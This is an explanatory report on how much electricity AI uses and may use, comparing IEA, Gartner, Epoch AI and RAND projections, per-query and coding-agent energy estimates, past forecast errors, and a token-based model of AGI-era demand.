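# Advanced AI and energy: how much it may use, how much it may help supply, and how both are projected

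## How AI's energy use is measured, and how much it uses now

Data centres, the buildings that house the computers behind artificial intelligence (AI), use electricity to build AI models, answer the requests people send them and remove the resulting heat. In 2025, the world's data centres used a little under 2% of the world's electricity, though many of them did work unrelated to AI. The part of that electricity devoted to AI grew by about half that year.

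AI may also help to produce energy. It could run electricity grids better, speed up work on fusion or cheap solar power, or, if machines come to do most industrial work, build power plants with little human labour. Researchers have projected both AI's energy use and its contribution to supply, using methods that range from surveys of planned data centres to calculations about an economy that uses all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Many of the longer projections assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's cognitive work at a competitive cost. The natural starting point for any of these projections is AI's current energy use, which is less well known than one might expect.

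### Power and energy, training and inference

Power is the rate at which a machine uses energy, measured in watts (W). Energy is power added up over time, so a 1,000 W heater that runs for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour (kWh). A data centre that draws a steady gigawatt (GW, a billion watts) uses 8.76 terawatt-hours (TWh) in a year. Companies announce the power capacity of data centres in gigawatts, while agencies report their energy consumption in terawatt-hours.

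| | Power | Energy over a year |
|---|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 AI chip, at its rated power | 700 W | 6.1 MWh |
| xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis, early 2025, at full load | 300 MW | 2.6 TWh |
| United States, all electricity, 2023 | 460 GW on average | 4,000 TWh |
| World, all electricity, 2024 | 3.2 TW on average | 28,000 TWh |

The chip's rating appears in *Quantum Combinatorial Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025), which puts the power draw of the node around an H100 at about 1.5 kW under full load. The totals for national and world electricity consumption follow from figures quoted in *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published estimates of AI energy use. Data centres used 176 TWh in the United States in 2023, or 4.4% of the country's electricity consumption, and 415 TWh worldwide in 2024, or about 1.5% of the world's. Studies of the very long run tend to use exajoules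 (EJ). One exajoule is about 278 TWh, so the world uses roughly 100 EJ of electricity a year.

AI uses this electricity for two kinds of work. Training builds a model by adjusting billions of numerical weights until the model predicts its training data well. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both consist of arithmetic, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. "Compute" means the total amount of this arithmetic. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a recent leading training run took around 10²⁶ FLOP and that one chatbot reply takes something like 10¹⁴. On those figures, a training run takes as much compute as a trillion replies, or nearly three years of replies at a billion a day. At the three companies Ostrovsky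 compares (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final training runs took less than a quarter of the compute used for research and development, and experiments, dead ends and unreleased models took the rest.

### Compute times intensity

Nearly every projection of AI's electricity use, however elaborate, rests on one identity:

electricity = quantity of compute × energy per unit of compute

The last factor, the energy intensity of compute, includes the energy used by the chips, the rest of the server, the conversion of power from the grid's voltage to the chip's, and cooling. An H100 performs at best about 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). At that rate, 10²⁶ operations take 20 GWh. But chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data. If they reach 40% of their peak speed while drawing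 full power, the run takes 50 GWh. If they also account for only half of the site's electricity, it takes 100 GWh, five times the first figure, though neither assumption is extreme.

Operators commonly report a building's overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the electricity entering the site divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. Google's fleet averages 1.09. The sources in Bahi's database assume 1.12 for Microsoft, 1.14 for Amazon and 1.27 for the Chinese developer DeepSeek, while the average in the Uptime Institute's 2024 survey of data centres was 1.56. PUE doesn't measure overhead inside the server, where ordinary processors, memory and network links also draw power. Ostrovsky reports that less than half of an AI data centre's power goes to the AI chips themselves, which is roughly consistent with the H100's 700 W in a node of 1.5 kW. Multiplying chip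 power by a PUE of 1.1 therefore gives about half of the data centre's actual power use.

Epoch AI estimates that AI chips perform 40% more calculation per joule each year, which means their efficiency doubles about every two years. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gives a larger figure in *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026), a 150-fold gain since 2016, whereas doubling every two years would yield only about a 32-fold gain in a decade. Much of the difference is presumably due to number formats. Newer chips can calculate with 8-bit or 4-bit numbers where older ones used 16 bits or more, so they do more operations per joule, but each operation is less precise. Hausfather's comparison of Nvidia's recent B300 with the H100 of 2022, which shows a 3.8-fold gain in three years, also uses the B300's lowest precision.

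Training compute has grown faster than chip efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the power required to train leading models doubles every year. Because chips also become 1.4 times as efficient each year, this implies that the compute in those training runs grew about 2.8-fold a year. The record power capacity of a single data centre has grown faster than training power, doubling every ten months since mid-2024.

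### The world total

The best-known estimate comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026) estimates that data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, an average of 55 GW and 17% more than the year before. Consumption at AI-focused data centres rose by 50%. Modern Power Systems reported that global electricity demand grew by 3%, so data centres' share of it rose from about 1.5% to about 1.7%. Data centre consumption has recently grown faster than its average since 2017, which Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* puts at 12% a year. The IEA's projection for 2030 rose from 950 TWh in April 2026 to roughly 1,000 TWh in November, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026).

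The 485 TWh figure is an estimate, not a metered total. Analysts build such totals from server shipments, data on individual facilities and assumptions about how heavily the servers are used. The consultancy Gartner estimated 447 TWh for the same year, 8% lower. The two figures are reasonably close, but even for a year that is already over, they differ by more than half of the annual growth under discussion.

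AI's own share is less certain. Gartner attributes 31% of its 565 TWh estimate for 2026 to servers optimised for AI, which is an average of 20 GW over the year. Ostrovsky estimates that AI computing will draw tens of gigawatts by mid-2026, comparable to the peak demand of New York state. Gartner's figure is consistent only with the lower end of Ostrovsky's range. The estimates may differ partly because one is a yearly average and the other is the power that installed chips can draw, and partly because the analysts count different things as AI.

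Better data for the United States may be coming. The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics office, started three voluntary pilot studies in March 2026. EIA (2026) identified 196 companies with data centres in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, DC, and planned to ask each for the energy consumption of at least one site. In April, the agency told two senators that it intended to make a national survey mandatory, according to Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026). On 27 November it proposed an annual form for every data centre with at least 1 MW of computing capacity, about 1,400 respondents, because no source comprehensively measures how much energy data centres use. The proposal does not settle whether companies would have to respond, as Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) points out, and the survey would not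 run before 2027.

### Energy per query

Estimates of the energy used to answer an ordinary chat prompt have converged. Google measured a median of 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) per text prompt to its Gemini assistant on its own machines. OpenAI's chief executive gave a figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query, without explaining how it was calculated. Microsoft researchers Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues modelled large-scale services in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (Joule, 2026) and found a median of 0.31 Wh, with the middle half of cases between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. All three companies have an interest in low figures, but the five estimates Bahi found for default chat systems, which lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh, include some that outside groups modelled from public data.

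Some estimates are much larger, such as the 3 Wh that one researcher published in 2023. Some of these rest on early guesses about hardware. Others come from test benches that handle one request at a time, whereas a commercial service processes many users' requests together and fetches the model's weights from memory once for all of them. The 2025 preprint of the Microsoft paper lists test-bench estimates of about 1 to 2.25 Wh and calculates that ignoring techniques like this overstates consumption by a factor of 4 to 20. Estimates also differ in what they count. Google's 0.24 Wh falls to 0.10 Wh if only the active AI chips are included, and Ostrovsky's 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply is higher partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. Even at 0.6 Wh, an average American household would have to send over 400 messages a day to raise its electricity use by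 1%.

Other tasks take far more, and the evidence about them is thinner. Bahi adjusted the published figures to a common boundary (chips, server and building, without idle machines or the manufacture of the hardware) and took a median for each task:

| Task | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Answer from a "reasoning" model, which writes out long intermediate steps | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
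| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task delegated to a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

These values also become outdated quickly. The IEA finds that the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, and Google reports a 33-fold drop for its median prompt between May 2024 and May 2025. Most of these declines came from better models and software, since chips that improve by 40% a year can explain only a small part. Lower energy use per task also encourages more use, which is known as the rebound effect, so total energy use could still rise or fall.

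### Why agents use so much more

An agent is an AI model that works through a task in steps. It reads files, runs a command and uses the result to decide what to do next, and each step is a new call to the model. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that agents doing programming tasks consume orders of magnitude more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than chat does, and that most of the cost comes from what they read.

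The reason is that each call carries the whole history of the job so far. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) uses production data from GitHub's Copilot coding agent, in which the median request has 68,000 tokens of context and only 247 tokens of output. A chat query in comparable data has about 900 tokens of context and 90 of output. Services cache intermediate results for the old text to avoid recomputing them, and about 93% of Copilot's context comes from this cache. But the model still has to fetch the stored results for the entire context from memory for every new token it writes, so the amount of fetching is roughly context times output. By that measure, the median agent request requires nearly 200 times as much fetching as the chat query, though its output is less than three times as long.

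The main unknown is how much energy it takes to fetch cached text, and this affects energy estimates based on two people's usage logs. Over eight weeks, Hausfather typed 1,138 prompts into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. These led to more than 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, 96% of them cached text that the model read again. Hausfather estimates that this used about 170 kWh in total, with bounds of 70 and 330 kWh. The central estimate works out to around 150 Wh per prompt and 3 kWh a day. Bahi's figure for an agent task is this same estimate, so it is not independent confirmation.

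The other log covers one engineer's use of the same product over ten weeks, with 752 tasks and almost a billion tokens, 95% of them cached. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) estimates the energy used in two ways. EcoLogits, an established tool that bases its estimates on a model's output and not its input, gives 10 kWh. The paper's own method, which adds the energy needed to fetch the context, gives 250 kWh, with a range of 105 to 585 kWh depending on the size of the undisclosed models.

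On a comparable basis, the three estimates are about 10, 53 (Hausfather's) and 250 Wh per million tokens, for the same product and a very similar mix of tokens. The lowest is hard to defend, since fetching data from memory certainly takes energy. The highest comes from Vartziotis and colleagues, who calibrated their method on requests with 500 tokens in and 500 out, about a hundredth of the length of those in the log. They place their own figures at or towards the high end of what is plausible. If a chip uses only as much energy per bit fetched as an H100 does when streaming from memory at full power, their total falls by a factor of about three, which would bring it close to Hausfather's. Nobody outside the companies has checked any of these estimates against measured energy use.

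Working in steps does not in itself use a lot of energy. In *AgentStop* (2026), a small model running on consumer hardware used about 3 Wh per failed programming task, though such a task could take 50 or 60 calls. The high figures come from large models processing long histories, and users have some control over both model size and history length. Vartziotis and colleagues calculate that starting each task with an empty history would have cut their estimate by up to 61%.

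Companies could easily narrow this uncertainty, but they mostly haven't. In the sources Bahi reviewed, only Google, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral publish per-query figures, and Mistral's cover emissions and water rather than energy. No provider has published measurements for its leading video or agent systems. Anthropic, whose agent produced both logs, has published no per-prompt or per-token figures.

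The gap matters because whether personal use of AI noticeably affects electricity demand depends on how much people use agents. By Bahi's rule, a billion people each using 24 Wh a day would draw an average of one gigawatt. A billion chat answers a day draw about 14 MW, or about 0.03% of the 55 GW that all the world's data centres drew in 2025. If a billion people each delegated ten tasks a day to an agent and also asked twenty short questions, they would draw about 63 GW, more than all those data centres. The low and high ends of Bahi's ranges give 25 and 122 GW for the same use.

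### What a chip-hour costs

Ostrovsky notes that energy is a small cost compared with hardware. The hardware in Colossus, a site needing about 300 MW, cost an estimated $7 billion in early 2025. That is about $23,000 per kilowatt, or $35,000 per H100, at 1.5 kW of site power each. Spread over four years of continuous running, the hardware costs $1.00 an hour per H100. Electricity adds 12 cents, assuming a price of 8 cents per kWh, which is close to what large industrial customers pay in the United States. Electricity therefore makes up roughly 11% of the combined cost of $1.12 an hour.

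Electricity's share of the total cost depends somewhat on the assumptions. At the average American household's price of about 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would be a fifth. Keeping the chips for six years instead of four raises the share to 15%, because the hardware costs less per hour. Interest at 10% lowers it to 9%, and counting land, buildings and staff would lower it further. In all these cases, very cheap power would do little to make AI cheaper, although plentiful power might allow much more of it.

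Electricity would have to cost far more than 8 cents per kWh before an operator who already owns the chip would save money by switching it off. Switching it off does not recover the hardware cost, so it makes sense to keep running the chip as long as an hour's income exceeds the cost of an hour's electricity. The break-even electricity price is the hourly income divided by the chip's 1.5 kW power draw. If competition has pushed income down to $1.12 an hour, just enough to cover all costs, the break-even price is 75 cents per kWh, about nine times the assumed price. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, also an assumption, the break-even price is $1.33 per kWh. A company deciding whether to buy the chip has to earn back the hardware cost as well, so at $2 an hour it could afford up to 67 cents per kWh.

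### What long-run projections have to assume

Projections for later decades differ mainly in the quantity of compute and the energy per unit that they assume. The quantity of compute depends on how much work AI will do, which could range from answering somewhat more questions than today to, with AGI, doing most of the cognitive work in the economy. The energy per unit depends on how long chips and software keep improving, and whether users continue to use efficiency gains for longer and harder tasks. Multiplying the two gives the electricity AI would use if enough were available. Actual use also depends on how fast power plants, grids and equipment factories can expand, which some authors expect AI to speed up. Where supply falls short, an AI company that can afford 67 cents per kWh will outbid a household paying 17 cents, unless regulators or voters decide otherwise.

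## Forecasts to 2035 from equipment, company plans and past trends

For the next few years, AI companies can run only as much compute as chip factories can supply and power grids can connect. Many forecasters therefore count the servers that manufacturers expect to ship and work out how much electricity those servers will use. Others extrapolate past growth in computing or chip sales and estimate how much power it would take. The results differ widely. In the IEA's latest central path, data centres' electricity consumption grows by about 16% a year to 2030, while in an extrapolation by RAND, an American research institute, AI's power needs grow by almost 70% a year. The gap exists partly because the forecasters count different things and partly because they disagree about how many chips the world can make.

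### Counting servers

The IEA's model follows a method that Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California developed over two decades. Spencer and Singh (2026), the lead authors of the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI*, describe it in an annex. The modellers begin with yearly server shipments, past and projected, which they take mostly from market research firms. Adding up the shipments and removing machines that have reached the end of their assumed life gives the number of servers in use. The average draw of each server is then:

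average power = idle power + (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation

A server that draws 200 W when idle and 500 W at full load averages 260 W if it is busy 20% of the time. The modellers add storage and network equipment, then multiply the total by PUE to account for the building's overhead. They do this separately for each region and for three types of data centre: "hyperscale" sites run by companies such as Google and Amazon, "colocation" sites that rent out space or machines, and "enterprise" sites that firms run for themselves.

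For 2030, the central projection (the Base Case) has 174 GW of computing equipment running at 48% of capacity on average, with a PUE of 1.29:

174 GW × 8,760 hours × 0.48 × 1.29 ≈ 944 TWh

The IEA rounds this to 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity. The equivalent figures for 2025 were 82 GW and a PUE of 1.38. Lower overhead cuts the 2030 total by about 7%. Utilisation barely changes, so nearly all the growth comes from installing more equipment. Shipments of AI chips are the most important input. In the Base Case they rise 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or 17% a year, in line with industry projections. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres triples to about 465 TWh.

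### Bottlenecks and company plans

A developer can build a data centre in two or three years. Much of what the site depends on takes longer, according to Spencer and Singh:

| Item | Waiting time or outlook in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Memory for AI chips | Shortage until at least late 2027; a new factory takes about two years |
| Transformers | Two to three years |
| Gas turbines | About five years |
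| Grid connection | Five to ten years in many places |

Chip packaging, the last stage of production, was a constraint in 2025, but memory then became the tighter limit. A leading AI system held less than 150 gigabytes of memory in 2023 and will probably hold over 1,000 by 2027. The fast memory that AI chips need also takes three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026. Analysts cited by Spencer and Singh estimate that memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. The Base Case has about 20 GW a year by 2030.

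*AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) concludes from the IEA's November outlook that grids may now be the bigger obstacle. More than 2,500 GW of projects worldwide, including power plants and batteries as well as data centres, are waiting for a connection. The IEA calculates that yearly grid spending would have to rise by half, from $400 billion, to meet the demand it forecasts for 2030.

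Company plans suggest much faster growth than the IEA projects, but they are a poor guide to what companies will build. In Texas, the queue of large users seeking a connection, mostly data centres, grew from 63 GW in December 2024 to over 230 GW in January 2026, more than twice the state's record peak demand of 85 GW. Many of these projects are at an early stage, and some are speculative.

Construction gives firmer evidence. The IEA used satellite images to track 21 very large AI sites in the United States, each with a planned capacity between 600 MW and 5 GW. By early 2026 the companies had built a little over 6 GW at these sites, three times as much as 18 months earlier. Morales reports that the November outlook includes 93 such sites, with a combined projected capacity of about 50 GW. Finance could also slow construction, since the IEA's April path requires $3.9 trillion of investment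 between 2026 and 2030, more than the companies can pay from their own income.

### The IEA's four cases

The IEA varies its assumptions in three alternative cases. The last column shows its projections for 2035 from a year earlier, published in *Energy demand from AI* (2025).

| Case | What sets it apart | 2030 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | 2035, as projected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | Faster adoption of AI; investment and policy clear the bottlenecks | 1,008 | 1,637 | over 1,700 |
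| Base | Industry shipment projections and present bottlenecks | 945 | 1,193 | about 1,200 |
| High Efficiency | Same demand for digital services as Base, met with less energy | 868 | 1,013 | 970 |
| Headwinds | Slower adoption, disappointing returns, local delays | 833 | 942 | about 700 |

The IEA's cases for 2030 are close together because supply limits hold down the highest one and investment already under way supports the lowest. By 2035 the highest is 74% above the lowest. The IEA assigns no probabilities to the cases and calls its 2035 figures exploratory.

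In 2025 the IEA's Lift-Off Case had consumption tripling by 2030, to roughly 1,250 TWh, but the IEA has since cut this to 1,008 TWh because of the bottlenecks. *The IEA Weighs in*, written by a peer reviewer of the 2025 report, describes this as the only significant change. Spencer and Singh also call the Headwinds Case largely unchanged, but its 2035 figure rose by a third. The IEA's November projection of roughly 1,000 TWh is about the same as the Lift-Off Case in April. According to Euronews, the November figure comes from a scenario based on governments' stated policies, so the two may not match exactly. Even so, the April range was probably too narrow, since its upper end became the central estimate within seven months.

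In the annex's figures for 2035, all of the electricity saved in the High Efficiency Case comes from enterprise sites, which use 37 TWh instead of the 234 TWh in the Base Case. Hyperscale and colocation sites use slightly more than in the Base Case. The saving appears to depend largely on firms closing their own server rooms and moving the work elsewhere, more than on changes in AI.

### Extending past trends

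Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the American electricity industry, took the other approach in *Scaling Intelligence* (2025). They wanted to know how much power the largest single training run would draw in 2030. The calculation divides the run's compute by the efficiency of the hardware and the time available:

power = compute ÷ (operations per joule × length of the run)

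Compute for leading training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, and Epoch AI expects that to continue. Chips become about 1.4 times as efficient each year. Developers have also lengthened training runs by 26% to 50% a year, which spreads the work out and reduces the power needed at any moment. But many runs now exceed 100 days, and a company that trains for much longer risks finishing with an outdated model. Epoch AI therefore expects run length to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Using the middle of each range, we can estimate that the power needed for a leading run grows by a factor of 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.15), or about 2.8, each year.

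A limit on run length might instead slow the growth of compute, in which case companies would not need the extra power. To allow for this, Epoch AI also extends the historical growth in training power, 2.2-fold a year. Growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year puts the largest run at 4 to 16 GW in 2030. The top of that range is four times the bottom because the difference between the two rates compounds over five years. Epoch AI did not model whether anyone could supply that much power, and says the upper end may not be feasible.

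Epoch AI considers over 100 GW of total AI capacity plausible worldwide by 2030, half of it in the United States. It drew on growth in chip production and in companies' capital spending, and on other groups' estimates.

RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025), which summarises a report by Pilz, Mahmood and Heim, gives much higher figures for AI data centres, 68 GW in 2027 and 327 GW in 2030. The extrapolation depends on the supply of AI chips continuing to grow exponentially (quoted in TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*). RAND also projected that training could require 8 GW at a single location by 2030, within Epoch AI's range.

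### Where the gap comes from

| Projection | Growth per year | Level in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| IEA, all data centres (November 2026) | 16% | 1,000 TWh |
| IEA, AI-focused data centres (April 2026) | about 25% | 465 TWh |
| Epoch AI, all AI capacity | about 58% | over 100 GW |
| RAND, all AI capacity, from 2027 | 69% | 327 GW |
| Epoch AI, largest training run | 120–190% | 4–16 GW |

The 16% is an average over two very different kinds of data centre. Those not focused on AI used about two-thirds of data-centre electricity in 2025, and their consumption grows by only about 8% a year in the Base Case.

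Epoch AI's and the IEA's projections agree more closely than their growth rates suggest. At the IEA's average load of 48%, a data centre fleet that uses 465 TWh a year has a capacity of about 110 GW, so the two projections end at nearly the same level. They start further apart, because Epoch AI assumed about 5 GW of AI capacity in the United States and another 5 GW elsewhere, whereas the IEA's figures imply around 35 GW at AI-focused data centres in 2025, some of it presumably for other work. The largest training run's power use can grow faster than AI's total power use only for a while, because it does so by taking a larger share of that total.

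The remaining disagreement, with RAND, is about chips. To get from 68 GW in 2027 to 327 GW in 2030, the industry would have to add 86 GW a year, more than three times what memory makers can support through 2027 and over four times what the IEA expects in 2030. Factories could expand faster than the IEA assumes, but reaching RAND's figure by 2030 would take an extraordinary expansion.

The IEA's Base Case also has a weak point, because it requires growth in electricity use at AI-focused data centres to halve almost at once, from 50% in 2025 to an average of 25% a year. If use instead kept growing by 50% a year from its base of about 150 TWh, it would exceed 1,100 TWh by 2030. At RAND's growth rate of 69%, it would reach about 2,100 TWh, half the electricity the United States uses now.

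### How earlier forecasts turned out

Warnings that computers would overwhelm the grid are older than modern AI. In 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in *Forbes* that the internet used 8% of American electricity and that the digital economy could use half of it within a decade. Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked the inputs and found that the 8% figure was about eight times too high. For instance, Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 W, several times the actual amount.

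Actual growth was fast in the early 2000s and then nearly stopped. In the standard account, published in *Science* in 2020, Eric Masanet, Koomey and colleagues estimated that the world's data centres used 194 TWh in 2010 and 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of 6%, while the amount of computing work rose 6.5-fold. Work grew by 26% a year and the energy used per unit of work fell by 20% a year, so the two almost exactly cancelled out. Multiplying 2010 consumption by the growth in work would have overestimated 2018 consumption by a factor of six.

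The flat period then ended. The IEA's estimate of 415 TWh for 2024 is twice the 2018 figure from Masanet and colleagues, so a forecast that extended the flat trend would have been just as wrong, but too low instead of too high.

Forecasts made since the launch of ChatGPT have been both too high and too low. In January 2024 the IEA said that data centres and cryptocurrency mining could together use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. Gartner's estimate for data centres in 2026 is 565 TWh, and mining would have had to grow about fourfold from 2022 to make up the difference. Alex de Vries estimated in *Joule* in 2023 that new AI servers would use 85 to 134 TWh a year by 2027, based on how many Nvidia was likely to ship. Gartner's estimate for AI servers in 2026 is already about 175 TWh. De Vries counted only Nvidia's servers, but the supply of chips still seems to have grown faster than he expected.

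According to VentureBeat's *How AI's energy hunger upends its procurement strategy*, EPRI forecast in 2024 that American data centres would increase their consumption by up to 166% by 2030, and estimated that a ChatGPT request used 2.9 Wh. The estimate per request is about ten times the figures that companies have since released, but even EPRI's highest forecast for total consumption is slightly below the IEA's current projection. Applied to the IEA's estimate of 154 TWh for 2023, growth of 166% gives about 410 TWh, compared with 426 TWh for the United States in the IEA's Base Case.

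It is too early to say much about the forecasts made in 2025. The IEA considers that year's 17% growth in line with its projections. RAND expected AI to need 10 GW more capacity in 2025, which is compatible with the 17 GW that the IEA estimates all data centres added. One year of data hardly distinguishes the two methods, since they diverge mainly after 2027.

### Will efficiency hold demand down again?

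Koomey, who reviewed the IEA's 2026 report, has repeatedly urged caution about forecasts of soaring demand. One reason for caution is the record of such forecasts since 1999. Utilities and equipment makers also stand to gain from high forecasts, and connection queues include projects that no one will build.

There is also a good technical argument. Spencer and Singh cite research finding that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement a year. If chips also do 35% more work per joule each year, the energy needed for a fixed result falls by a factor of 3.8 annually, far faster than in the 2010s. AI companies have a strong incentive to pursue such savings when they cannot get a larger grid connection, because more work per watt gives them more to sell.

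So far, efficiency gains in AI have gone towards doing more work rather than using less electricity. If energy per task fell tenfold in 2025, in line with the IEA's estimate, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half, then the number of tasks, holding difficulty constant, must have grown about fifteenfold. Active users at the major providers tripled over the past year, so the remaining factor of five would have to come from each user doing more or asking for harder things. These figures give only a rough idea of how large the rebound has been.

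Some of the savings of the 2010s are also hard to repeat. Firms replaced many underused servers with fewer, busier ones. In the earlier example, two servers that are each busy 20% of the time together draw 520 W, while one server doing the work of both draws 320 W. Firms also moved work from their own server rooms to hyperscale sites, which have much lower overhead. Enterprise sites still used 115 TWh in 2025, with a PUE of 1.89. If all of them had matched the hyperscale average of 1.13, they would have used about 46 TWh less, but data centres' total electricity use grew by roughly 70 TWh that year.

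The outcome depends mostly on what people will use AI for. Chat uses too little electricity to account for the data centres that companies are planning. Spencer and Singh calculate that even ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches, would use only 3.6 TWh a year at 1 Wh each, which is a high estimate. The projected growth depends on new uses such as agents, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). The IEA estimates that an agent that reasons at length uses about 50 Wh a task. But companies have not published how they expect to divide their planned capacity between agents, video, training and other work, so outsiders cannot check whether there will be enough demand to use it.

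Efficiency seems unlikely to keep consumption flat before 2030. Companies have already committed money to the servers, and as long as AI chips are scarce, their owners will want to keep them busy. A plateau seems more plausible in the 2030s, especially if AI agents disappoint or if customers find that small models are good enough for most work. The IEA's original Headwinds Case included a plateau at around 700 TWh, which the IEA compared to the early 2010s.

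### What these methods take for granted

Counting equipment works best over the few years for which manufacturers have orders and factory plans. The IEA's shipment projections extend about five years, and its figures for 2035 need further assumptions about how quickly the bottlenecks ease. The waiting times for turbines, transformers and memory reflect how people run factories and building sites today. The model does not account for AI shortening them, for instance by designing equipment, speeding up permits or operating robots that build power plants. The IEA's main scenarios also exclude the extra energy that people and firms would use if AI made the economy grow faster. Spencer and Singh estimate that effect separately.

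Trend extrapolation ignores prices and even the present limits on supply, so its projected growth does not slow when power becomes scarce or a training run becomes too expensive. Epoch AI regards the growth of compute after 2030 as the main uncertainty, because a leading model would by then cost hundreds of billions of dollars. If the upper end of its range continued to grow 2.9-fold a year until 2035, a single training run would draw 3.3 TW, about as much as the world's average electricity consumption in 2025.

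## Energy demand calculated from the work AI would do

Forecasts based on chips leave open what people will do with those chips. Some analysts therefore start from the other end. They assume that AI does a given amount of work, for instance as much as a billion full-time employees, and ask how much electricity that would take. This makes it possible to study an economy with AGI, well beyond the years that factory plans cover. The calculation multiplies five factors:

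electricity = worker-equivalents × hours × tokens per hour × energy per token × overhead

A worker-equivalent is however much AI it takes to do one employee's work. The overhead is the building's PUE.

### Working back from prices

In 2026 an engineer with a background in energy posted a model of this kind on an online forum. AI companies publish very little about energy per token, so the engineer inferred it from what customers pay. The model is a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws each input at random from a range, repeats this hundreds of times, and gives the spread of results.

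| Input | Range | Central value |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per eight-hour workday | 0.5–70 million | 12 million |
| Price per million tokens | $0.05–$9 | $1.40 |
| Cost of running the service, as a share of price | 20–120% | 60% |
| Electricity, as a share of that cost | 5–20% | 12% |
| Price of electricity per kWh | 4–8 cents | 6 cents |

At the central values, a day's work takes $16.80 worth of tokens. The provider spends about $10 of this on running the service, including $1.20 for 20 kWh of electricity. A billion worker-equivalents working 250 days a year would then use 5,000 TWh, more than the United States uses now. The author estimates about 20,000 TWh for AI work equal to that of the whole human workforce, and 100,000 TWh for five times the workforce, which is over three times the world's present electricity consumption.

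The author acknowledges that this estimate is uncertain. The first version assumed 140 million tokens a workday at $5 per million. A reader then pointed to examples from the research firm SemiAnalysis, in which eight hours of an analyst's work seemed to take 7 to 30 million tokens at about $1 per million. The author lowered both inputs, which reduced the energy for a given amount of work roughly fortyfold. Those examples were jobs like building financial models and charts, which are fairly easy to split up and check. Research, management, or work that an agent has to attempt several times before anyone accepts it might take far more tokens. The author also doubts that a human workday is the right unit, because AI systems can be copied, specialised and run in parallel.

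The model's most likely value for tokens, 200,000 a day, is below its own minimum, so the average of 12 million comes almost entirely from the top of the range. The author also asks whether AI could do half the world's work by 2030 if power companies raised their annual output by 1,000 TWh each year for four years. At 15 million tokens a workday, the model gives 11,000 TWh. Because electricity use is proportional to tokens in the model, staying within the added 4,000 TWh would allow only about 5.5 million tokens a workday, not the roughly 10 million the author concludes might fit.

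### A worked example

Usage logs give another way to estimate energy per token. Hausfather's log of eight weeks with a coding agent came to 53 Wh per million tokens. Suppose, then, that the servers use 50 Wh per million tokens, that a workday takes 10 million tokens (1.25 million an hour), and that each worker-equivalent works 2,000 hours a year in a building with a PUE of 1.2:

1 billion × 2,000 hours × 1.25 million tokens = 2.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens

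2.5 × 10¹⁸ tokens × 50 Wh per million × 1.2 = 150 TWh

This is about half a percent of the world's electricity. The formula multiplies its inputs, so making any one of them ten times larger gives 1,500 TWh, and ten times smaller gives 15 TWh. The inputs differ in how far each could realistically change.

| Input | Value used | Realistic range | Result (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker-equivalents | 1 billion | 0.36–3.6 billion (a tenth of the world's workers, or all of them) | 54–540 |
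| Hours a year | 2,000 | 1,300–2,200 | 98–165 |
| Tokens per hour | 1.25 million | 0.06–8.75 million | 7.5–1,050 |
| Energy per million tokens | 50 Wh | 10–250 Wh | 30–750 |
| Overhead | 1.2 | 1.09–1.56 | 136–195 |

Tokens per hour is the most important unknown, with a 140-fold range, followed by energy per token. Token use also ranks first in the forum model's sensitivity analysis. Overhead and hours could not change tenfold, because PUE cannot fall below 1 and a year has only 8,760 hours. The number of worker-equivalents is a choice of scenario.

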